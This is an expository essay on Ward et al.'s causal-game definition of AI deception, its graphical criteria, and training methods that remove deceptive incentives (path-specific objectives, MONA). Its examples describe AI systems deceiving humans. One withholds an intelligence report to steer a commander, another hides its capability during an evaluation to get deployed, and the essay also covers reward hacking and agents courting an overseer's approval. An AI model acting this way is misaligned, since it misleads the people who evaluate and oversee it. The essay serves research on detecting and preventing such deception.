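# Graphical Criteria for Deception and Two Ways to Prevent It: Ward et al.'s Causal-Game Results

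## Deception defined in a causal game

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that a change in the first can produce a change in the second. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, examines whether one can tell from such a graph that an AI system could gain by deceiving someone. It defines deception for agents in a causal graph, gives conditions on the graph under which deception can occur, and proposes ways to train a system that does not deceive. The conditions and the training methods both rest on the definition, which refers only to an agent's behaviour, meaning what it does and what it would have done if things had been different.

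The framework is the structural causal game, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues built by combining causal models with game theory in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Its graph has chance variables, which describe the environment, and decision and utility variables, which represent the choices and payoffs of particular agents. Arrows into a decision, called information links, show which variables the agent observes before choosing. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing based on what it observes. A setting assigns a value to every random input of the game, and a setting together with a policy for every agent determines the value of every variable. The agents are at a Nash equilibrium when none of them could raise its own expected utility by changing only its own policy.

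### The war game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) adapts a small example from the economics of signalling. A signaller, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its own type, but the target, T, does not. S decides whether to defend or retreat (D^S), and T sees what S did before deciding whether to attack (D^T). S gets 2 if T does not attack, and a further 1 for taking the action its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

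In the graph, S's type has an information link to D^S but not to D^T, so T can learn about the type only through S's choice.

Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. S might always defend, or it might follow the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

| S's policy | S's payoff when strong | S's payoff when weak | S's expected return | T's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
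| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

A weak S that defends loses 1 utility by acting against its preference but gains 2 by avoiding an attack. Since S is weak one time in ten, bluffing raises its expected utility by 0.1 and lowers T's by the same amount. If S always defends, T learns nothing from seeing it defend. The odds that S is strong stay at nine to one, so T still does better by not attacking. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for S to always defend and for T to attack only if S retreats.

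If S were strong less than half the time, T would do better to attack an S that always defends, so the bluff would fail.

### Belief, intention, deception

Ward and colleagues start from a philosophical definition in Thomas Carson's 2010 book *Lying and Deception*. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Belief and intention are both hard to attribute to a machine, so each needs a behavioural substitute.

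Let φ be a proposition, a true-or-false statement about the game's variables such as "S is strong". An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. The test for belief adds an information link from φ to the agent's decision and compares the agent's behaviour in this altered game with its behaviour in the real one.

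In the setting where S is weak, S defends and T holds off. T would still have held off if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T falsely believes that S is strong.

This notion of belief requires less than the everyday one. In the war game, T correctly puts the chance that S is strong at 0.9, but acts as it would if it were certain. Philosophers call this acceptance, and Ward and colleagues argue that it is what matters between agents with reasons to influence each other's behaviour. They also concede that an all-or-nothing belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one would. This matters somewhat in the war game, because S's bluff leaves T's estimate unchanged and only withholds the information that an honest retreat would have revealed.

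For intention, the guiding thought is that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for acting. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this into a test. Take the policy π that the agent chose and a reference policy π′ that it could have followed instead. Now guarantee the outcome, so that it happens as it would under π whichever policy the agent follows. The agent intentionally caused the outcome if

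expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcome guaranteed.

If the alternative becomes at least as good once the outcome is guaranteed, then π was worth choosing because it secured the outcome. The test can guarantee several outcomes together, each in only some settings, but the set of outcomes and settings must be minimal. If a smaller set would do, the surplus does not count as intended, which excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the payout were guaranteed, so he intended the payout. He would still light it if the car's destruction were guaranteed, so that was an unintended side effect.

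In the war game, the relevant outcome is T not attacking, and the natural reference policy is the honest one. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) also uses this reference. If T never attacked, S would prefer the honest policy, which would give S a utility of 3 every time, compared with 2.9 for always defending. S therefore defends when weak in order to keep T from attacking, so it intentionally causes T's decision.

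Under the honest policy, a strong S defends and T already doesn't attack, so guaranteeing that T doesn't attack is necessary only when S is weak. That guarantee raises the honest policy's expected utility from 2.8 to 3. Relative to the honest policy, the minimality requirement therefore implies that S intentionally causes T not to attack only when S is weak, which is also the only time T's belief is false.

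The result depends on the choice of reference policy. If always defending is compared with always retreating, the test fails, because S gets only 2.1 from always retreating even when T is guaranteed to hold off. An analyst who left the honest policy out of the comparison would therefore find no intention.

With both notions in place, S deceives T about φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
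2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
3. S does not believe φ.

When S is weak, the calculations above show that the first two conditions hold. S observes that φ is false and still defends, as it would if it were strong. Because observing that φ is false does not change its action, S fails the second half of the test for belief. It therefore does not believe that it is strong, so the third condition also holds and S deceives T.

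The definition does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that it also covers deception through true statements and strategic omission.

Whether S deceives T depends on the agents' policies, and the same game can have an equilibrium without deception. Suppose S always retreats and T attacks only if S defends. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, and T still wrongly believes that a weak S is strong. But a weak S that retreats acts as an honest S would, so relative to the honest policy it has not intentionally caused T not to attack, and so has not deceived T.

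### Two cases the definition excludes

A definition of deception ought to leave out honest accidents. Ward and colleagues try theirs on two.

In one example, a submarine S must tell another submarine, T, where a minefield lies. S reports the location honestly, but T receives a noisy version of the message and ends up with a false belief, so the second condition holds. The third also holds, since S's message tracks the true location and S acts on the truth. But S does not intend T's wrong turn, which results from the message but is not a reason for sending it. S does want to influence where T goes, but it wants T to go the right way. A guarantee that T would go the wrong way in the noisy settings would give S no reason to prefer a different message.

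In a hostile variant from the 2024 paper on intention, a spy signals to send submarines into a minefield. The spy intends the outcome when the signal steers them there. If the signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that, even if the spy welcomes it, because it would have happened anyway.

The other accident involves a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate. The umpire mistakenly sees the ball land in and calls it in. The player now has a false belief, and the umpire meant the player to accept the call. But the umpire acts as though φ, the claim that the ball was in, is true, and would have called the ball out if it had looked out. The umpire therefore believes φ, so the third condition is not met and the error is honest.

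### Signallers whose behaviour never depends on the truth

The third condition requires only that S not believe φ, so an agent whose behaviour does not depend on φ always meets it. In the war game, nothing S does depends on its strength. By the behavioural test, a weak S therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although we would ordinarily say it knows it is weak. Starace and colleagues describe belief in such cases as unidentifiable from behaviour.

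Starace and colleagues narrow the definition when they adapt it to algorithms, requiring that the deceiver would behave differently if φ were true. The war game was built to illustrate deception, but it would no longer count under this requirement, because a weak S defends and would also have defended had it been strong.

That is the best argument for keeping the condition broad. Saying the same thing whatever the facts are is about the simplest deceptive strategy, and in the war game it is also S's best reply to T. A definition that required the deceiver's behaviour to vary with the truth would count selective lying as deception but not constant bluffing. A system trained purely for reward could easily learn to bluff every time.

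The drawback is that the condition no longer separates a signaller who knows that φ is false from one who sincerely thinks it true. For example, a salesperson on commission might praise a faulty product that they think works, and would have praised it even if they had learned that it did not. They meant the praise to secure the sale, and the buyer would have walked away had they known about the fault. Since the praise did not depend on φ, the proposition that the product works, the salesperson "does not believe" φ and has deceived the buyer. Yet the salesperson's opinion was as sincere as the umpire's, and the two differ only in what each would have done in a situation that never arose. Some people will still accept the verdict because they think indifference to the truth is bad enough.

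The broad third condition also admits systems whose reports have no relation to the truth, so only the intention condition excludes them. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which anyone judging by the outcome alone would call deceit. The program's report is independent of the facts, so it meets the third condition, and if the user is taken in, it meets the second too. But nothing in the program selects a report for its effect on the user. The coin flips would be the same even if the user's reaction were guaranteed, so the program fails the first condition, intention.

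Definitions that drop intention must handle such cases another way. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) asks whether a signal systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves intent out of its working definition, because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Fair coins might escape the survey's test because they are not systematic enough. Coins weighted towards trading and keeping quiet probably would not, even though the weighting gives the program no more purpose than it had. That may be the right result for someone who cares mainly about harm to the receiver. But the worry about attributing intentions has less force against the causal-game definition than it first appears, because "intention" there means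 only that another policy would be as good if a certain outcome were guaranteed. Checking this in a real model is still hard, and the problem comes up again with shielding.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour. Ward and Everitt, who both worked on the NeurIPS paper, have since tried another approach to what an agent believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent its own model of the world, separate from the true one, and calls an answer honest if it reports what is most probable under the agent's model. A football referee who overrules a correct call because he mistakenly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes is honest on this account, though his decision is wrong. The sincere salesperson would also count as honest.

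But developers usually cannot inspect the agent's model, and training based only on behaviour cannot fully make up for that. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, a training method that does not discriminate between equally capable agents may produce one that says what the evaluator would think, even if the evaluator's feedback is perfect throughout training. The behavioural definition misjudges the salesperson, but an observer who can vary what the agents see and what outcomes they face can apply it without inspecting their internals.

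## What the graph must contain for deception to occur

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* presents graphical criteria for deception as its main technical result. A graphical criterion is a condition one can check on the causal graph alone, without knowing the payoffs or probabilities. The conditions here follow from the definition of deception and from theorems in companion papers, mostly by the same authors, so they may differ in form from the criteria in the 2023 paper.

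A graphical criterion for a behaviour is sound if the behaviour can occur only in graphs that meet it. It is complete if every graph that meets it allows the behaviour for some choice of functions and probabilities. Soundness matters more for safety, because it lets a developer rule out deception by changing the graph so that it fails the criterion.

### When an agent can intend an outcome

S deceives T only if it intentionally causes T's decision. In their 2024 paper on intention, Ward et al. prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable O only if a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) runs from the agent's decision D through O to its utility U.

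The proof of soundness uses the minimality requirement, which excludes any outcome that is unnecessary to the test for intention. If no path leads from D to O, then in any given setting O takes the same value whichever policy the agent follows. Guaranteeing that value changes nothing, so the agent did not intend it. If a path leads from D to O but none leads from O to U, guaranteeing O's outcome may change O but cannot change the agent's utility, so the minimality requirement excludes it too. In the garage fire example, no arrow leads from Alice's car to Bob's utility, which is enough to show that Bob did not intend to destroy the car.

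To prove completeness, Ward and colleagues take any graph with such a path and choose functions that produce intention. Every variable has at least two possible values, one of which can be called high and another low. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and any other utility variables stay constant, so the agent gets more utility by choosing high than by choosing low. If O were guaranteed to be high, everything after it on the path would be high too, and choosing low would be just as good. The agent therefore chose high in order to make O high. Since this works on any graph with the path, no condition on the graph alone could rule out more cases.

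Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had already proved in *Agent Incentives* that the same criterion is sound and complete for an instrumental control incentive, which is an agent's incentive to influence a variable as a means to utility. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, changing the agent's decision would alter its expected utility when the change can reach utility only through that variable. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts shift a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. If clicks are the system's utility, the graph allows an incentive to shift opinions. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to control them because its posts cannot affect them.

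Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the incentive concerns what all optimal policies have in common. They share a criterion because both require that the decision can affect utility through the variable.

### Conditions for deception

For S to deceive T about a proposition φ:

1. A directed path must run from D^S through D^T to U^S.
2. At least one variable that φ mentions must have no information link to D^T.
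3. φ must bear on T's utility in a way that T's other observations do not already cover, provided that T plays optimally and breaks ties without regard to φ.

The path condition comes from the theorem on intention. That theorem covers one agent making one decision, so applying it to a two-agent game requires fixing T's policy. T then reacts to what it observes by a set rule, like any other part of the environment, and D^T becomes a chance variable. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) takes the same step to reduce a game to a single agent's decision problem (a MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a graph of a game like the ones used here). With D^T in place of O, the theorem requires a path D^S → D^T → U^S, where each arrow may stand for a longer chain. The only links into a decision are information links, so T must observe either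 S's action or something that action affects.

This condition depends on defining deception as intentional. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses a definition that doesn't require intention. In one example, an AI system predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault, and its reward depends only on the precision of its prediction. It gives coordinates too precise for a human to interpret, so the human learns nothing and has to guess. Under the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human as a side effect of pursuing accuracy, but under the 2023 definition it cannot deceive the human, because no path leads from the human's guess to the system's utility. The path condition would be too narrow for a developer who mainly cares whether the human ends up informed.

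The observation condition follows from the test for belief. If T observes every variable that φ mentions and φ is false, T's action is its response to seeing that φ is false. But to believe φ, T must act differently from how it would if it saw that φ was false. So T cannot falsely believe φ. T must observe the variables themselves for this to hold. The submarine in the minefield example observed only a noisy message, so it could still be wrong.

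In the 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues prove the related result that no agent has an incentive to signal a variable to T if T observes that variable at every decision T makes. They define S as having an incentive to signal a variable if S has an incentive to influence T's decision in the original game but would have none in a game where T could observe the variable. If T already observes it, the two games are the same, so S cannot meet both conditions. Observation therefore prevents deception under both approaches, although the 2022 definition lets T choose a new best response whenever S changes policy, while the test for intention holds T's policy fixed.

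The relevance condition is based on the fact that T believes φ only if seeing that φ was false would change its action. Everitt and colleagues give a sound and complete criterion for when an observation could raise an agent's expected utility. To apply it, one adds a link from the variable to the decision and checks whether any path still connects the variable to the utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. If no path does, some optimal policy ignores the variable. If T follows such a policy, it acts the same whether φ is true or false, so it has no belief about φ.

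For example, Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades, where race affects which high school a student attends and the school affects the grade. Knowing a student's race would help the university predict the grade if it didn't know the school, but not if it did. So a fact can matter to T but be of no use given what T already knows.

The condition includes a rule about ties because T could otherwise use φ to choose between two actions that are equally good for it, even when φ is irrelevant. People often act on facts that don't affect their interests, so with a human target it is safer to rely on the path and observation conditions.

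The definition also requires that S not believe φ, but this adds no requirement for the graph, since an S that never responds to φ meets the condition. S does not have to observe φ. In another example from the 2022 paper, an AI system can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The system prefers that a human commander not launch a nuclear strike, while the commander wants to launch only if the report predicts an enemy attack. If such a prediction is less likely than not, a commander who gets no report will not launch, so the system withholds the report.

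Now suppose the report did predict an attack. The commander acts as if it had predicted none. The system withheld the report to prevent a launch, and would have done the same if it had known the report's contents. It therefore deceived the commander about something it did not know, and this is deception under the 2023 definition as well.

### Removing arrows from the war game

The war game meets all three conditions when φ is "S is strong". T sees what S does, and an attack lowers S's payoff, so a path runs from D^S through D^T to U^S. T does not observe S's type, and the type affects T's payoff. The table shows the result of removing each of the graph's seven arrows individually.

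| Arrow removed | Can S still deceive T about its type? |
|---|---|
| D^S → D^T | No. S cannot influence T. |
| D^T → U^S | No. S has nothing to gain from preventing an attack. |
| Type → U^T | No, if T ignores irrelevant facts. T has no use for knowing S's type. |
| D^T → U^T | No, if T ignores irrelevant facts. T's choice no longer affects its payoff, so nothing it could learn would help. |
| Type → D^S | Only if T reacts to a signal that carries no information. |
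| Type → U^S | Yes, for some payoffs. |
| D^S → U^S | Yes, for some payoffs. |

Removing D^S → D^T, as Sahbane and colleagues do in training, does not correct T's beliefs. T can no longer see what S does, so it relies on the nine-to-one odds that S is strong and decides not to attack. A weak S still benefits from T's mistake but has not deceived T.

S can deceive T even without the arrow from S's type to U^S, when S's preferences cannot depend on its type. Suppose that S gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for retreating, whether it is strong or weak, and that T attacks only if S retreats. Always defending then gives S an expected utility of 2, and the honest policy gives 1.9. If T were guaranteed not to attack when S is weak, the honest policy would give 2.1, so a weak S defends in order to prevent an attack. Now suppose that S cares only about avoiding an attack, which also removes D^S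 → U^S. Always defending still gives 2, while the honest policy gives 1.8, or 2 with the guarantee. The test for intention requires only that the guarantee make the honest policy as good as always defending, so S still deceives T when weak.

S can still deceive T if the link from S's type to D^S is removed. Without the link, S does not know its own type and so cannot reveal it. If T ignored uninformative signals, it would hold off whatever S did, and S would have no influence. But a Nash equilibrium also allows T to attack any S that retreats, because this threat does not lower T's payoff as long as S never retreats. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 2 to a weak S and nothing to a strong one, and that S has no other preferences. S then always defends because of the threat, and when it is weak, it deceives T about a type that neither of them knows.

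### What the conditions leave open

Deception can occur in a graph that meets the conditions, but it need not. If S is strong less than half the time, the war game has the same graph but the bluff fails. In the nuclear example, if the report is more likely than not to predict an attack, a commander who doesn't receive it will launch, so the system's best policy is to deliver it. The graph and payoffs are the same as in the version where the system deceives the commander, and only the probability differs.

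Much honest advice also meets the conditions. For example, suppose a navigation app's reward depends on whether drivers arrive on time. Its advice affects the driver's route, the route affects its reward, and the driver cannot see the traffic ahead but would benefit from knowing about it. Deception is possible in this graph, though the app may have no reason to deceive the driver. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphs cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

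A graph can also meet all three conditions and still leave no room for deception. The war game without the link from S's type to D^S meets them, but if T ignores uninformative signals, no choice of payoffs would let S deceive T. For such a T, the conditions would also have to require that something S can affect is worth T's attention.

Even with that addition, the completeness theorem for intention would not prove the conditions complete for deception. In its proof, every variable on the path can be assigned whatever function is needed, but in a game T chooses its own policy. A proof for deception would have to find payoffs under which T's policy serves T's interests and T is mistaken in the same setting where S intended its decision. The war game provides such payoffs for only one graph.

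### Premises

The conditions can rule out deception only if the graph is correct. A missing arrow can hide an incentive, and behavioural data may not reveal the omission. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams of the same situation, one without the arrow from a variable to the agent's utility. Both fit the same statistics under every policy, but only the complete diagram shows the incentive to control the variable. Similarly, suppose a sales bot's messages fully determine whether customers buy, and purchases determine its commission. A diagram in which the commission depends directly on the messages would fit the data but have no path through the customers' decisions.

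A superfluous arrow on the path from D^S to U^S can only cause a false alarm. A superfluous information link from φ to D^T is more dangerous, because it makes T look better informed than it is. A developer who is unsure about an arrow should therefore draw it if it would give S influence over T, and leave it out if it would let T see the facts. Everitt and colleagues point out that many causal relationships follow from how developers design an agent and its objective. This helps developers determine the arrows into U^S, but it is harder to establish what a human overseer notices. Relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a causal diagram, as when an AI system discovers a new way to reach the target.

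The theorems also assume that the random inputs to different variables are independent. The relevance condition depends on this assumption, because a hidden common cause of φ and T's payoff can make φ useful to T even though the graph shows no connection. The developer can fix this by adding the common cause to the graph as a variable, but only if they know about it. The argument for the path condition hardly depends on independence, since it compares outcomes one setting of these inputs at a time.

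The results also assume that each agent makes a single decision. One can treat an agent's whole policy as one decision, or fix its policies for later decisions and analyse the present one, but Ward and colleagues leave the general case to future work. With several decisions, timing also matters, because a target who learns the truth before its last decision may already have acted on a false belief.

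Finally, the conditions assume that the agents and the modeller share a model of the game. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption in their incomplete-information influence diagrams. These diagrams give each agent its own model of the game, including a model of what the others believe, and mark one model as true.

Ward et al.'s main example is an evaluation. An AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It observes its capability and reports it as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human is testing for honesty, and gets 1 for deploying a system that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that did not, and 0 for not deploying. The human sees both the capability and the report, and so deploys only a truthful system. A system with the correct model would therefore report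 truthfully.

But the system's model is wrong. In it, the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, sees only the report, and gets 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability. If the system always reports low capability, this imagined human learns nothing from the report. Deploying then yields an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the imagined human deploys. A highly capable system therefore hides its capability. The real human recognizes that the report is false and refuses to deploy the system. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game. Foxabbott and colleagues derive it by working out how the system expects the human to respond, then the system's best reply to that, and then the human's best reply to what the system actually does.

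In the true graph, an information link runs from the system's capability to the human's decision, so the observation condition correctly implies that the system cannot deceive the human about that capability. But the system can still try, because its own model lacks the link. To rule out attempts as well, a developer would have to check the conditions against the system's model, which is much harder to inspect.

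The reverse error would be worse. Suppose the system's model were correct and the human wrongly believed they could see the system's capability. An analyst who drew the graph from the human's account would conclude that deception was impossible, but the human would deploy a highly capable system that had reported low capability.

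## Path-specific objectives: training without reward for influencing the target

S can deceive T only if a path runs from S's action through T's decision to S's utility. Developers can seldom break that path in deployment, since a system is of little use if nobody reacts to what it does, but they can leave T's reaction out of the training objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to do this for any variable that an agent should not use as a means to an end. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* applies their method to prevent deception.

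### Scoring an action without its effect on a protected variable

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. One example is the political beliefs of a recommender system's users. Ranking those beliefs may be unethical, so the developer cannot simply reward the right ones, but can make sure that the system gets no reward for changing them. The same approach suits an asset's price, which the law may forbid a trading system to manipulate.

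The method starts from a causal graph in which the developer has marked the delicate variable, Z. In a copy of this model, used only for training, the developer removes every path from the agent's action to Z. Z then needs a value from somewhere else, so the developer fills in a natural distribution: the values Z would take if the agent chose some default action ā. The agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of

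U(a, Z(ā)),

which is the utility that would result if the agent did a but Z turned out as it would have under ā. This is a path-specific objective, because it counts only the effects of a that travel along the remaining paths. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is this utility minus the utility of ā, but subtracting the same amount from every action does not change which one is best.

The formula combines two courses of events that could not both happen. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such combinations with a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, one can ask how the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would be if the lecture were online. A path-specific objective that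 protected attendance would be based on the reverse case, which is how the students would do with the lecture online but attendance as if it were offline. A lecturer who followed this objective might still put lectures online, but never to change attendance.

An instrumental control incentive over Z requires a path from the agent's action to Z. The training model has no such path, so the agent does not have this incentive.

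Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the natural distribution:

- A policy baseline uses the values Z would take if the agent followed some trusted policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how Z tends to change from its present state, whatever the agent does.
- A fixed state keeps Z at its present value, which works if Z would not change much anyway.

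Everitt and colleagues give an example of a fixed state in *Agent Incentives*. They propose a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's original preferences, so it gains nothing by shifting those preferences.

Whichever the developer chooses, the filled-in value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If Z responds to the agent as it does in the real environment, the incentive returns, because the objective is then that of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward.

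### The war game with T's reaction fixed

Sahbane and colleagues adapt the method to causal games. Their algorithm removes the arrows that a graphical criterion picks out, fills in values for the variables that have lost an arrow, and trains the agent in the resulting game. In the war game, it removes D^S → D^T, so T's decision no longer responds to S's.

S gets 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 if S takes the action its type prefers. In the training game, S can affect only the second part of this payoff. If T attacks with probability q, the honest policy yields 2(1 − q) + 1 and always defending yields 2(1 − q) + 0.9. Honesty is better by 0.1 whatever q is. This remains true if the probability of attack depends on S's type, since S still cannot affect that probability.

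| T's decision | S's return if honest | S's return if it always defends |
|---|---|---|
| Real game: attack only if S retreats | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Policy baseline: what T would do if S were honest | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| State baseline: attack half the time | 2 | 1.9 |
| Fixed state: never attack | 3 | 2.9 |

When Sahbane and colleagues trained S in this way, it learned the honest policy.

The natural distribution makes no difference here because the payoffs add. Suppose instead that a weak S under attack gets 1 for defending and 0 for retreating, the reverse of the original payoffs, and nothing else changes. If T never attacks in training, a weak S gets 3 for retreating and 2 for defending, so it learns to be honest. But if T acts in training as it would against an honest S, it attacks every weak S. A weak S then learns to defend, because that gives it 1 instead of 0. In the real game, T sees S defending,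 takes it to be strong and does not attack.

So S learns to bluff although nothing in training rewarded it for influencing T. Judged by its payoffs in the real game, S even passes the test for intention, because always defending yields 2.9 and the honest policy 2.7, but the honest policy would yield 3 if T were guaranteed not to attack a weak S. One could reply that S's real goal is the objective it trained on, under which T's reaction makes no difference, so S does not intend to influence T, but T is misled either way. The natural distribution that produces the bluff is a policy baseline with honesty as the trusted policy, which a careful developer might well choose first.

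### Experiments on barging and recommending

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. The agent can push the person into the river and then take the short route. The delicate variable is the person's position, which the objective treats as fixed, with the person on the path.

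To measure the harm, Farquhar and colleagues also computed a return that subtracts 11 for barging. They didn't train the agents on it because the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Return with the harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
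| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent with random actions sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short way because the path is clear. It responds to the person's position but does not try to change it. This good behaviour is limited, because the agent also has no reason to help the person out of the river.

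The second experiment used a simulated content recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. The systems learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best performers replaced the worst. This selection favoured systems that had made their users more predictable. To remove that advantage, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and filled in natural preferences when they scored the systems for selection. They left users' loyalty unprotected because they thought a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service.

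Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three natural distributions slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. The policy baseline, which used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

The method removed the reward for changing users' preferences, but those preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew fond of whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

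### What the guarantee assumes

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in the modified model, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate variable. Concluding that the system will not deceive anyone requires several further assumptions.

After training, the agent acts in a world where the missing arrows exist. It keeps its policy, but the incentive returns if the developer continues training it on people's actual reactions. The proof also covers only incentives that come from the objective. If a system already tends to mislead people, this training doesn't discourage that unless honesty scores higher. Honesty does score higher in the war game, because each type of S has a preferred action. If S's only goal were to avoid an attack, every policy would score the same in training, so an S that already bluffs could keep bluffing.

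The developer must also have the right graph and be able to at least partly observe the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe. Sahbane and colleagues partly avoid this problem by protecting T's decision instead of its belief.

A larger assumption is that side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Their method is designed for stable variables that are still vulnerable to deliberate attempts. They compare these to a file repository that users must type out a command to delete, which prevents accidents but does not stop someone who wants to delete the files.

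It is doubtful whether a target's beliefs are stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many different influences. Someone who learns about a subject mainly from one AI system lacks the protection of varied influences. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case where beliefs are not stable. The content a user finds most interesting may happen to be content that would radicalize them, in which case a recommender with no incentive to change the user's views would still radicalize them. One example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree.

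The objective is also hard to calculate when the agent acts over several steps. Suppose a chatbot's answer affects what the user asks next, and that question affects both the chatbot's reward and the user's beliefs. If the beliefs are delicate, the reward is calculated from the question that follows the actual answer, but the beliefs are calculated from the question that would have followed the default answer. No experiment can show both questions for the same user on the same occasion, so path-specific effects over several steps cannot in general be identified from experiments, even with unlimited data.

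A simulation avoids the problem because the developer can run it twice with the same random inputs. Outside a simulation, the developer has to make further assumptions or approximate. A poor approximation does not bring back the incentive, as long as the filled-in beliefs do not depend on the chatbot's action. But the chatbot then trains on reactions that people would not really have, and the altered war game shows how such reactions can teach an agent to mislead.

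Even if all these assumptions hold, the method has a drawback. Removing D^S → D^T removes every incentive for S to influence T, including incentives to teach, persuade or coordinate with T. The navigation app, for example, is rewarded when drivers arrive on time. If the training model fixes the driver's route, good advice gets no more reward than bad advice, and the app has no incentive to learn which roads are clear. Sahbane and colleagues built a betting game in which S can gain utility only by influencing T, and an agent trained with this method learned nothing there. The method suits systems that affect people's beliefs while doing some other task, but not advisers, whose whole task is to affect what people believe and do.

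### MONA: removing incentives over later steps

The same graphical criterion can show how to remove an agent's incentive to influence its own future rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), use it to address multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can recognize why each step is useful.

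Their theorem concerns the agent's incentives when it chooses an action. An ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the action's immediate result and the reward and approval for that action. The proof applies the path criterion. An ordinary agent's utility includes all later rewards, and a chain of states links its action to each of them. A MONA agent's utility excludes those rewards, so no path to its utility passes through the later states.

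The theorem does not rule out influencing the overseer. A path still runs from the action through the overseer's approval to the agent's utility, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. If the overseer is T, this is the path that deception requires. MONA removes the motive for deception that is rewarded only later, such as winning someone's trust now to exploit it in a later step. It does not stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear if they approve of the answer immediately. A path-specific objective that protected the overseer's approval would remove the motive for this too, but the agent would then have no approval to learn from.

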